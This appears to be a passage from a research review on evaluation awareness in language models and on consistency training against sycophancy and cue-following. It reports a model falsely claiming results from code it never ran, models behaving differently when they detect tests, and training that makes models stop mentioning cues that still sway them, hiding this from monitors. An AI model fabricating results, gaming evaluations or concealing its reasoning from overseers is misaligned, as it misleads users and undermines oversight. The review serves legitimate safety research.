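To measure the effect on conduct, researchers need the same task in test-like and ordinary forms. They could, for example, compare how often a coding assistant reports results from code it never ran. An early version of Mythos 5.1 did this in a chat where it could not run code. It wrote two versions of a game's computer opponent and then claimed that one had won decisively "in my runs". Anthropic's tool indicated that the model knew it had invented the result. The test-like form of such a task might have an invented company and tidy, numbered requirements, and the ordinary form the uneven detail of a real project. The code, the facts and the model's permissions should be the same in both, because a change in any of them could justify a change in conduct.

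Each form also needs several wordings. Let p(c, w) be the rate of false claims in context c under wording w. With W wordings of each form, the effect of looking like a test is

D = (1/W) Σ p(test, w) − (1/W) Σ p(ordinary, w).

If the rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of D is about σ√(2/W), not counting chance variation between replies. If σ is 10 percentage points, the standard error is 10 points with two wordings and 4.5 with ten. With only two wordings, a difference of 8 points could therefore easily come from the choice of wordings.

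Researchers should also ask the model, in separate runs, whether each version looks like a test. If it finds the two forms equally realistic, a D of zero could hide a large difference between g and b. If the form affects conduct only through the model's belief that it is in a test, the earlier formula gives

difference in conduct = D / (h − f), where the difference is that between believing and not believing it is in a test.

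For example, if D is 6 points and the recognition term is 0.6, the estimated difference is 10 points. Models may recognise a test less often when nobody asks whether it is one, so measuring recognition by asking could overstate it and make this estimate too low.

### How close published studies come

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, come closest to this design, although they measured refusals and harmful compliance rather than honesty. They worded each of 20 tasks in two ways and presented each version in three frames: as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request (the neutral frame). They sampled seven replies to each prompt. OLMo 3 7B Instruct refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation frame, 55.0% in the live frame and 47.5% in the neutral frame. The difference between the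 evaluation and neutral frames was statistically significant, but the one between the evaluation and live frames could easily be due to chance.

Models from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families tended to refuse more in the live frame than in the evaluation frame, by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The OLMo model did the same before its further training, which suggests that the training reversed the pattern. But the differences between families mostly disappeared when a second judge model labelled the replies. The first judge assessed whether the model helped with the task, while the second assessed whether the reply contained unsafe material.

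Each frame had only one wording, although each task had two, so adding tasks can't show whether an effect comes from the idea of an evaluation or from the particular sentence used to express it. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" also includes the word "safety", which alone might make a model more careful.

Burnat and Davidson plan to check whether frames matter more than paraphrases by comparing the absolute sizes of their effects within each task. Chance will inflate the frame effects slightly more, because each frame's refusal rate for a task is based on 14 replies and each paraphrase's on 21. For a model that refuses half the time regardless of frame or wording, chance alone would produce an average difference of roughly 15 percentage points between two frames and 12 between two paraphrases.

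*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. To separate testing from mere monitoring, the researchers also compared two notes about logging. Refusals of harmful requests were 4.6 points higher with a note that a safety team would review the logs than with one that the logs were for improving the product.

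The announcement also brought refusals of harmful requests in the Indian languages, which had been less frequent, level with those in English. Models that recognise a test could therefore look equally careful in every language when they are less careful with ordinary users of some languages. However, each note had only one wording per language, and the models gave only one reply to each prompt.

*Value Leakage* (2026) extends the evidence beyond refusals by examining how a model's own values bias its answers. It reports that this bias fell greatly when every prompt began with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The paper infers that the models probably had not silently recognised the original prompts as tests, because the announcement would then have had no effect. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since the sentence could also have strengthened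 a mild suspicion or prompted the models to take more care.

In all three studies, the model is told it is being tested, so it doesn't have to work this out. This helps show how conduct changes when a model believes it is in a test, but a model may treat the statement as a request for caution. Most tests include no such statement, so their results also depend on how well models recognise subtler signs.

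Testing several wordings matters even for a well-known scenario. Henselmans, Libert and Zwart revisited a published scenario that checks whether a model's compliance with requests depends on how it believes its developer will use the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed no sign of this under the published wording, but significant differences in compliance appeared when the researchers paraphrased it. The researchers suggest that targeted fixes had worked only for the exact prompts used in training. Burnat and Davidson likewise recommend regularly changing the wording of test announcements, because developers could train a model to ignore the published announcements while it still responds to others.

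None of these studies combines implicit signs of a test, several wordings of each form and a measure of honesty or another behaviour besides refusal. Devbunova's prompts would be a good starting point because they include the same user messages with and without a benchmark format. Researchers could check that the rewriting had not changed what the user was asking, then compare the accuracy and expressed confidence of a model's answers to both versions.

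## Training a model to match its own answer to a neutral prompt

Once a test shows that a cue changes a model's behaviour, developers can try to remove the difference by fine-tuning the model on good replies to prompts that contain the cue. They could write these replies themselves, but the model can often supply them. For example, if it correctly tells a user who asks plainly that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds, developers can train it to give the same reply to a user who says they believe it does. Consistency training teaches a model to behave alike across related prompts in this way, usually with its own responses as the standard.

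### The general objective

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, describe these methods with a formula from Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. It has three components:

- a source of variation, which produces versions τ of a question x, for example by adding a cue;
- a target of agreement f, which is whatever should match across versions, such as the words of the reply or the model's activations;
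- a distance d, which measures how far two of these targets are apart.

With θ standing for the model's weights, training lowers the average distance over questions and pairs of versions:

L(θ) = E[d(f_θ(x, τ₁), f_θ(x, τ₂))].

An objective that rewards only consistency gives a perfect score to a model that answers "it depends" to everything. Most methods avoid this by recording the original model's response to the reference prompt, then training only the response to the other version to match it. Pres and colleagues would combine consistency with an ordinary training objective, which can be as simple as a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

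When the model's answer to the neutral prompt is the fixed target, the result of training is only as good as that answer. Africa and Mani found that if the answer is already sycophantic, training can spread the sycophancy or even strengthen it.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. For the vitamin question, it works as follows.

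1. Give the model the reference prompt, "Does vitamin C prevent colds?", and save its reply, which begins "No".
2. Add a cue to the prompt: "I'm fairly sure it does. Does vitamin C prevent colds?"
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved reply to the new prompt.

If y is the saved reply and x′ the prompt with the cue, the third step minimises

−Σ log p_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t), summed over the tokens y_t of the reply.

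This quantity falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the saved reply, given the tokens before it. The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, but it also leaves the model's ordinary errors in place. In the earlier vitamin example, perfect training would raise the rate of "no" answers with the cue from 70% to 95%, not to 100%.

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. In one example, the model's explanation is that oil spills reduce the supply of nutrients. When the prompt favours the opposite answer, the model produces an equally fluent explanation that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. The training set had 10,000 prompts with suggested answers and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general helpfulness. The suggested answers were random, so some were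 correct. If they had all been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested.

A control model received similar training on plain prompts and its own replies to them. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often each model changed its answer.

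| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example contains a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

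BCT nearly eliminated the effect of the cue it trained on and weakened most of the others. The control also improved, so only about 11 of the 16 points gained on the untrained cues are due to BCT. Varying the cue's wording helped. The model kept 63% of its original susceptibility to untrained cues when Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, and 80% when they used just one version.

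BCT has no neutral prompt to use as a reference for the order of options, because options have to appear in some order. It also doesn't ensure that a model will mention a cue that still influences it, and training can make such mentions rarer, a problem called obfuscation.

### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues tried to match the model's internal activations before it replies. They first ran a test called activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. They recorded its activations on a reference prompt, then substituted them for its activations on the same prompt with a cue added. The model avoided the wrong answer suggested by the user 49% of the time without patching, 65% with patching at one middle layer, and 86% with patching at all layers.

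The 86% is close to the best possible result. The model answered 61% of these questions correctly without a cue, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would avoid any particular one about 87% of the time. Patching therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect. How surprising this is depends on which tokens were patched. Irpan and colleagues describe patching every position in the prompt, which would leave almost no trace of the cue, but their diagram shows patching only at the final tokens that both prompts share.

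Activation consistency training, or ACT, teaches the model to produce the reference activations by itself. Let h_θ,t,l be the activations in the residual stream at token t after layer l, and let h₀,t,l be those of the original model. The loss is the average squared distance

E[‖h_θ,t,l(x′) − h₀,t,l(x)‖²],

taken over all layers and the matched tokens. Training treats the second term as fixed, so the activations on x′ move towards those on x.

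ACT compares activations only over the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", only "What is 2 + 2?" also appears in the reference prompt. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match all positions, the model's behaviour diverged. Matching only the shared ending was more stable, and it still counteracts the cue because the activations for the shared question carry information from the text before it.

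This choice makes ACT better suited to added text than to rewording, since a question and its translation may share only a question mark and the marker that closes the user's turn. Even with added text, the two prompts share a much shorter ending if the cue comes after the question.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared both methods with two alternatives. The first, a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimisation (DPO), raised the probability of the model's reply to the reference prompt relative to its reply to the prompt with the cue. The second fine-tuned each model on the older replies that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, with its percentage accuracy on the unmodified questions in brackets.

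| Model | Before training | Older replies | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.8 (52.8) | 72.0 (60.9) | 64.0 (58.6) | 61.7 (61.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 70.3 (77.3) | 71.9 (77.2) | 82.4 (77.7) | 80.0 (78.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 64.0 (65.3) | 66.1 (65.3) | 73.3 (66.5) | 74.0 (66.0) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 73.0 (79.7) | 72.5 (82.9) | 80.1 (83.3) | 79.5 (82.3) |
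| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 81.4 (66.4) | 73.0 (89.6) | 86.7 (87.8) | 89.2 (89.1) |

On the three larger Gemma models, ACT and BCT raised avoidance by 10 to 12 points without reducing accuracy. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. Training on the older replies lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which supports having a model generate its own targets. Fresh replies also follow the developer's current guidelines, so nobody has to rewrite answers by hand when those guidelines change.

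Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. That holds for the Gemma models, but on Gemini, tested with reasoning turned off, only BCT made a clear difference. Neither method fully removed the cue's effect. By the same calculation as before, Gemma 3 27B would avoid a particular wrong answer about 94% of the time if no one suggested it. When someone did, BCT raised the rate from 68% to 80%, which closes a little under half of the gap.

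The two methods also seem to work differently. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations on the two kinds of prompt moved further apart, even as the replies became more alike. ACT brought the activations together but hardly increased the probability of the saved replies.

### Matching MLP states and attention

Gautam and colleagues applied the same idea to two components inside each layer. Attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to 1. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately.

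To match MLP states, they took the network's intermediate activations for the same token in both prompts, a and b, and minimised the cosine distance

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

They left the MLP's weights unchanged and trained only small additions to the attention parameters, so the model had to change what information reached the MLP. To match attention, they treated the attention patterns as probability distributions and minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patterns with and without the cue. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it trains the model to attend to the question as it would without the cue.

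The table averages their results over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The first two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose an answer when the prompt favoured it. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users on an Anthropic benchmark, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Training | Cue's effect on MMLU | Cue's effect on held-out prompts | Agreement on Anthropic's benchmark |
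|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 28.9 | 90.3% |
| BCT | 32.3 | 23.6 | 79.3% |
| ACT | 0.4 | 1.1 | 79.7% |
| MLP matching | 3.5 | 5.9 | 83.8% |
| Attention matching | 2.7 | 0.5 | 83.9% |

The three methods that match internal states almost eliminated the effect of the cue on multiple-choice questions, but models trained with them still sided with the user about 80% of the time on Anthropic's benchmark. The models had apparently learned to ignore one kind of added text, which is much narrower than learning not to defer to users. BCT's average on that benchmark is misleading because Gemma 3 27B dropped from 92% to 46%, while the other four models fell by only 1 to 5 points.

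BCT did much worse here than in the earlier studies, possibly because of the training settings. Gautam and colleagues used 4,000 prompts and trained small additions to the weights, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly and tuned the learning rate for each method.

Matching replies has an advantage when the cue is a whole conversation. Gemma models produce increasingly distressed-sounding replies if a user keeps rejecting their answers. BCT reduced Gemma 3 27B's frustration score on maths puzzles, averaged over 20 turns, from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, while the three internal methods made the problem worse. Those methods have little to match because most of such a conversation has no counterpart in a neutral prompt, whereas BCT only needs an example of a calm reply.

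Training against one fault sometimes affected another. MLP matching on sycophancy prompts raised the frustration score to 5.91. BCT on disguised harmful requests, with no sycophancy prompts, cut the effect of a suggested answer to 42% of its original size. Yet the model still complied with about 50% of the harmful requests, whereas Irpan and colleagues' BCT had cut Gemini's compliance on the same benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. It is therefore unclear what the model learned that reduced its sycophancy. Any further training might reduce sycophancy a little, as it did for Chua and colleagues' control model, but BCT on frustrating conversations left 94% of it in place.

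Gautam and colleagues also compared how each method changed Gemma 3 4B's activations. The three internal methods shifted them in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. Gautam and colleagues take this as evidence that BCT corrects sycophancy through a different mechanism. But BCT barely reduced this model's sycophancy in their experiments, so the direction of its shift may reveal little about how BCT works when it succeeds. Irpan and colleagues' comparison is more informative, because BCT did make their version of the model less sycophantic.

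### Learning from the current model's replies

BCT collects its target replies once, before training, so the model practises only on replies that start well. If the trained model still opens a reply with "Yes, you're right", it has had little practice in recovering from that opening. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead train the model on replies it generates during training.

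Their method uses two copies of the model, a student that changes and a teacher that stays fixed. The student replies to the prompt with the cue, x′. The teacher sees the reference prompt, x, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. The training signal for token y_t is

δ_t = log p_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t) − log p₀(y_t | x, y_<t).

A positive value means the student gave the token a higher probability than the teacher did. Training lowers the student's probability for that token when the value is positive and raises it when the value is negative.

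Suppose each reply is a single word, and the teacher outputs "no" to the vitamin question 95% of the time, while the student, whose prompt includes the cue, outputs it 70% of the time. The signal is ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, when the student outputs "yes", and ln(0.70/0.95), or −0.31, when it outputs "no". The average over the student's replies is 0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31, or about 0.32. This average is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

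This average is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. BCT in effect minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the teacher's replies. Both divergences are smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly, but minimising them leads to different results when it can't. BCT mainly penalises the student for missing replies that the teacher might give, while on-policy training mainly penalises it for giving replies that the teacher would not. The latter seems closer to what a developer wants when the problem is an occasional sycophantic answer.

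Han and colleagues compared BCT with on-policy training on Qwen3 8B, Nemotron 30B and gpt-oss-20b, using about 14,000 pairs of prompts for training and 6,000 for testing. In one pair, the cue was the assertion "THE ANSWER IS C" in a question about inflation. On average, the models chose the wrong answer the user suggested 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Much of that 8.1% is probably ordinary error, because the on-policy models chose the wrong answer only 1 to 3 percentage points more often with the cue than without it.

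On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. BCT for sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. On-policy training takes more computation, since the student generates new replies throughout training and the teacher scores them.

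Han and colleagues argue that their method generalises better to unfamiliar inputs. Their sycophancy test offers limited support for this, because it used new questions in the same format as the training prompts. A stronger test would use new kinds of cue, as Chua and colleagues did.

The reference prompt can also contain more than the ordinary prompt. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt included a warning that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student's prompt contained only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. Training taught the student to mention such hazards without the warning. The reference prompt can therefore be any prompt that reliably produces the desired behaviour, but this method cannot teach the behaviour if no such prompt exists.

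### Training on paraphrases

These experiments mainly vary what surrounds a question, such as an opinion, an argument or a history of rejections, and keep the question's wording, register and language the same. Chua and colleagues also checked whether BCT on sycophancy made GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more consistent when GPT-4 reworded a question in ten ways. They measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so a lower score was possible. A model can evidently learn to disregard a user's suggestion without becoming less sensitive to rewording.

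Researchers who want that benefit probably have to include paraphrases in the training. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, did so in two stages. They had language models reword the instructions for 700 tasks and fine-tuned each model to give the same correct answer under every wording. The fine-tuned model then answered the reworded instructions and graded its own answers against the correct one, giving 0 for the wrong type of answer, 1 for the right type but wrong content and 2 for a correct answer. Further training favoured the answers that scored 2 over the rest.

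The table shows the share of pairs of answers to differently worded instructions that GPT-4 judged consistent.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Paraphrases added | Second stage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 65% | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 75% | 76% | 81% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which used no paraphrases, produced about a third of Vicuna's total gain. This fits the evidence that models become more consistent as they get better at a task. The other two stages each added about another third. Both relied on correct answers, so the method does more than teach a model to match itself, and it would be hard to apply to political questions or personal advice, which have no answer key. Zhao and colleagues also note that wordings written by models may be less varied than those of real users.

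Training a model to represent paraphrases similarly could make it overlook differences that matter. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a 2024 method that guards against this. The method brings the activations for paraphrased instructions closer together when the task input and answer are the same. It also pushes activations apart when the instruction is the same but the input and answer differ, so the model has to track content as well as disregard wording.

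Paraphrase training can also improve models that give scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that judge how well a robot has carried out an instruction. The wording of the instruction should not affect the score. Training Qwen3-VL 4B to reduce the variance of its scores across paraphrases cut its average error from about 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the kind of paraphrase. Variance fits the general objective because it is half the average squared difference between two independently drawn scores. Averaging the scores for several paraphrases also reduced the errors without training, but it requires running the model several times for each judgement.

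### Training across languages

BCT doesn't extend directly to translated prompts. If the reference prompt is in English and the other version is in French, training on the saved reply would teach the model to answer French speakers in English. A method for several languages has to translate the saved reply or compare only the part of the answer that should stay the same.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, take the first approach. They define consistency by comparing a model's distribution of replies in one language with the distribution produced by translating the prompt into another language and translating the replies back. In the notation for equivariance, if g translates the prompt, the reply to g(x), translated back, should match the reply to x. Their objective adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.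 Optimising it directly requires compute-intensive sampling from the current model, so they developed a version that needs less compute and can use replies collected in advance. It significantly improved consistency in tests covering 26 languages. But it gives up the fresh sampling that Han and colleagues found valuable, and it would be useful to know how much that worsens the results.

The second approach suits questions with short answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reduces each final answer to a common form, such as a number, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are probable in other languages. The standard can be the model's answers in English or its pooled answers in all languages. With English as the standard, the reward for answer y is roughly

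log(p(y | x, English) + ε),

where the small constant ε keeps the reward finite if the answer never appears in English.

The English and pooled standards can disagree. Suppose a model answers 12 in 80% of English samples and 15 in the rest, but in each of three other languages it answers 15 in 70% of samples and 12 in the rest. The English standard favours 12, while the pooled standard favours 15, which makes up 57.5% of all the answers. For mathematics, the English standard may well be better if the model is most accurate in English. For political questions, it may leave an English-centred bias, as may Nadeem and colleagues' adjustment of activations.

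This reward also does more than equalise probabilities, because a model scores highest by always giving the most probable answer under the standard. If 80% of its answers in English agree, training would push it towards giving that answer 100% of the time in every language. This is harmless when the majority answer is correct, but on an open question it could make the model sound certain in every language even though its original answers were divided.

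*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets out a fair way to compare such methods. It trains models either on English paired with one other language or on all the languages together, and it measures accuracy alongside consistency so that a method can't succeed by making a model equally wrong in every language. It also keeps all translations of a question together in either the training or the test data, because otherwise a model could learn an answer in German and appear consistent when tested on the same question in Thai. For free-text replies, the study measures similarity of meaning automatically, but such scores need care because they can miss a single "not" that reverses the verdict.

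These studies of paraphrase and language mostly measure whether models complete tasks or answer factual and mathematical questions consistently. They don't show that the same training would make models equally honest or equally resistant to flattery under every wording. They also don't isolate register or dialect, and training a model to copy the reference reply word for word in those cases would prevent justified changes of tone. The work on mathematics compares only final answers, and that method could be adapted here. A judge model would extract the verdict from each reply, and training would reward matching verdicts while leaving the model free to choose its tone.

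## Training that matches how often a behaviour occurs

Rewarding a model only for its verdict would also avoid a side effect of BCT. BCT trains the model to reproduce its whole reply to the reference prompt, and because that prompt contains no cue, the reply never mentions one. In the vitamin example, the model therefore also learns not to write "You mention that you're fairly sure, but the trials don't support this." If the cue still influences some answers, the model may no longer mention it in those answers either. The influence would then be harder to detect for people monitoring the model, who often read its reasoning to find out why it gave an answer.

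### Evidence that BCT hides cues

Imran and colleagues tested for obfuscation in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, both of which reasoned in writing before they answered. They trained each model on one cue, in which the user claims to have read an argument for a wrong answer, and then tested it on that cue and five others.

- The user suggests an answer.
- The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
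- An earlier turn makes it look as if the model has already given a wrong answer.
- Worked examples contain wrong answers.
- A small black square marks the correct option in the worked examples, but a wrong option in the test question.

The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and were much harder than the training questions.

To measure verbalisation, Imran and colleagues looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. They calculated the share of these responses that contained anything that would make no sense without the cue. BCT substantially reduced this share in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the other five. A control version of BCT that used only cue-free prompts left the share close to its original level, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the drop.

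Chance could explain part of the drop in how often the models mention the cue, because each model gave only one response per prompt and some answers would have switched anyway. Suppose 40 answers switch because of the cue and 10 by chance, and the model mentions the cue in 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 70% overall. If training cuts the first group to 10 and changes nothing else, the overall figure falls to 55%, although the rate within each group is the same as before. But this can't easily explain the results on gpt-oss-20b. BCT did not significantly reduce that model's average rate of switching on the five untrained cues, yet the model mentioned those cues much less often.

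### How rate matching works

Imran and colleagues designed RMCT to change how often a model follows a cue without constraining the rest of the response. It works as follows for each question.

1. Sample many responses to the prompt with the cue and to the reference prompt. The experiments used 128 of each.
2. Label each response T = 1 if it shows a chosen trait, such as giving the answer the cue favours, and T = 0 if it doesn't.
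3. Calculate the share of responses with the trait for the prompt with the cue, p, and for the reference prompt, p_ref.
4. Give each response to the prompt with the cue the reward r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p).
5. Use reinforcement learning to make responses with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

Suppose the model gives the cue's answer in 40% of responses when the cue is present and in 5% when it is absent. A response with that answer gets

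−(0.40 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) = −0.21,

and a response with any other answer gets

−(0.40 − 0.05)(0 − 0.40) = +0.14.

Since 40% of responses get the first reward and 60% get the second, the average is zero, and training makes the first kind of response less likely and the second more likely. If the rate later falls to 2%, below the reference, the signs reverse and a response that gives the cue's answer gets a reward of about +0.03. RMCT therefore trains the model toward the reference rate, even when a lower rate would be better.

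The formula comes from minimising ½(p − p_ref)², which is zero when the rates match. Its slope with respect to p is p − p_ref, so a larger gap produces larger rewards. Estimating the rates from N samples introduces an error of order 1/N, which is small when N is 128.

Two responses with the same answer get the same reward, whether or not they mention the cue. But training can still indirectly affect how often the model mentions the cue if mentions are correlated with answers. In the example above, suppose 30 of the 40 responses that follow the cue mention it, as do 15 of the 60 that don't. Responses that mention the cue then get −0.09 on average and the rest get +0.08, so training would discourage mentions. If the model mentioned cues mainly to reject them, training would encourage mentions instead.

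Imran and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They recommend choosing traits that concern only the outcome, such as the final answer, rather than the reasoning. This doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be unaffected. They cite a 2025 finding by Drori and colleagues that rewarding outputs alone can still make a model's reasoning look safer. A developer could add a separate reward for mentioning a cue, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

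### Results and costs

On the trained cue, both methods made the models switch to the cue's answer less often, and BCT had the larger effect. On the five untrained cues, the two methods worked about equally well for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, only RMCT reduced the average switching rate on those cues, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick with the wrong answer planted in an earlier turn.

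RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue in either model, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned those cues more often on average after training. But gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue significantly less. When Imran and colleagues trained on two cues at once, RMCT also reduced mentions somewhat, though much less than BCT did. The indirect pressure described above might explain both reductions.

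The difficulty of the test questions limits what the experiment shows about sycophancy. Without a cue, the models answered only 10% to 18% of the questions correctly, both before and after training. Since they were usually wrong on their own, following an argument for one of the options could be reasonable.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared RMCT with three other methods on the same, easier questions. Gupta also worked on the original RMCT study. This time the trained cue was the user's suggested answer. For questions that the models answered correctly without a cue, the table shows the percentage on which a cue made them give a particular wrong answer.

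| Training | Gemma 2 2B: trained cue | Gemma 2 2B: five other cues | Llama 3.1 8B: trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B: five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Attention matching | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

RMCT had the lowest figure in every column, but the Gemma results are partly misleading. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model that favours D will resist most cues for other letters even if it hasn't learned to ignore them. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for this preference, RMCT's improvement on the untrained cues was 19 percentage points, close to BCT's 16. RMCT kept a clear lead on Llama, which did not have this problem.

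At higher learning rates, RMCT made Gemma give the same answer to nearly everything. The reward can't prevent this, because the rates with and without the cue still match. Imran and colleagues describe an optional second reward that keeps the rate on the reference prompt near its original value, though they did not use it in their experiments. Gupta and colleagues added it, and at the learning rate they selected, Gemma lost its strong preference for one letter, but training still broke down at higher learning rates.

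Gupta and colleagues also reran RMCT in its original setup. At the middle of the three original learning rates, the share of answers that switched on the trained cue fell from 65% to 36%, compared with a fall to about 14% in the original logs. On the untrained cues, it fell from 42% to 38%, compared with 32% originally. The training run has only 16 updates, so results may vary a lot between runs, and technical differences could also have contributed to the gap. The rerun therefore supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size uncertain. Neither the rerun nor the comparison of four methods measured verbalisation, so the evidence that RMCT preserves it comes only from the original study.

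RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. For RMCT, Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each with two prompts and 128 responses per prompt, or 16,384 responses in total. For BCT, they used 2,048 questions with cues and 2,048 ordinary instructions, with one saved response to each, or 4,096 in total. In preliminary runs, BCT had no significant effect with fewer than about 2,000 questions. RMCT may therefore be better when good prompts are scarce, as with realistic test scenarios that take experts hours to write.

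### When no version is neutral

Many comparisons, such as French with English or a formal register with a casual one, have no obvious reference prompt because neither version is more neutral. RMCT can treat all versions as references and pull the behaviour's rate in each towards a target calculated from those rates, such as their average or minimum.

The effect of this training depends on which rate the model is trained to match. Suppose a model falsely claims that vitamin C prevents colds in 5% of replies to the plain question, 10% to the formal one, 15% to the French one, 20% to the tentative one and 30% when the user has professed a belief. Matching the average, 16%, would make the rate consistent but more than triple it for people who ask plainly. Matching the minimum would bring every version down to 5%. To use the minimum, a developer has to know that the trait is bad, but not which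 wording produces it least often.

The minimum is less suitable for traits that are sometimes appropriate, such as criticising a user's essay. If the true rate of criticism were 20% under all five wordings, the lowest of five estimates from 128 responses each would typically be about 16%. Training on the minimum would then keep pushing the rate down even though the model was already consistent, a bias that the average doesn't have.

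Because the reward depends only on the trait, the language and tone of the replies can still vary. The same approach could compare answers in ordinary chat with answers in JSON, where copying the reply word for word would break the format. For traits with more than two values, such as a mark out of ten, comparing averages is not enough. A model that gives every essay 5 under one wording, and half the essays 2 and half 8 under another, has the same average both times. Imran and colleagues propose applying the reward to each possible value separately, which minimises

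½ Σ (p_k − p_ref,k)²,

where p_k is the share of responses with value k.

Mirrored political requests, such as requests for essays on opposing sides of an issue, also have no neutral version. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies consistency training to models that treat matching topics from opposing political sides differently. With RMCT, the trait might be whether each essay gives the best-known arguments for its side.

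These uses of RMCT remain untested. Imran et al. and Gupta et al. both used multiple-choice questions with an added cue, and neither varied the language, register or format. Open-ended replies would also need a judge model to label the trait, and RMCT would build the judge's errors into the model. If the judge mislabelled polite French phrasing as agreement, training would change the French replies until the judge's labels showed equal rates of agreement, which could make the true rates unequal.

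### Equalising conduct in tests and in ordinary use

RMCT was developed mainly to address evaluation gaming. Using consistency training for this purpose goes back at least to November 2025, when Tim Hua proposed it in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*. He suggested training a model to behave well in openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to carry that behaviour over to realistic ones. The aim was for a model to "be a good AI in all situations", whether or not it recognised a test. Hua was not very confident that this would work.

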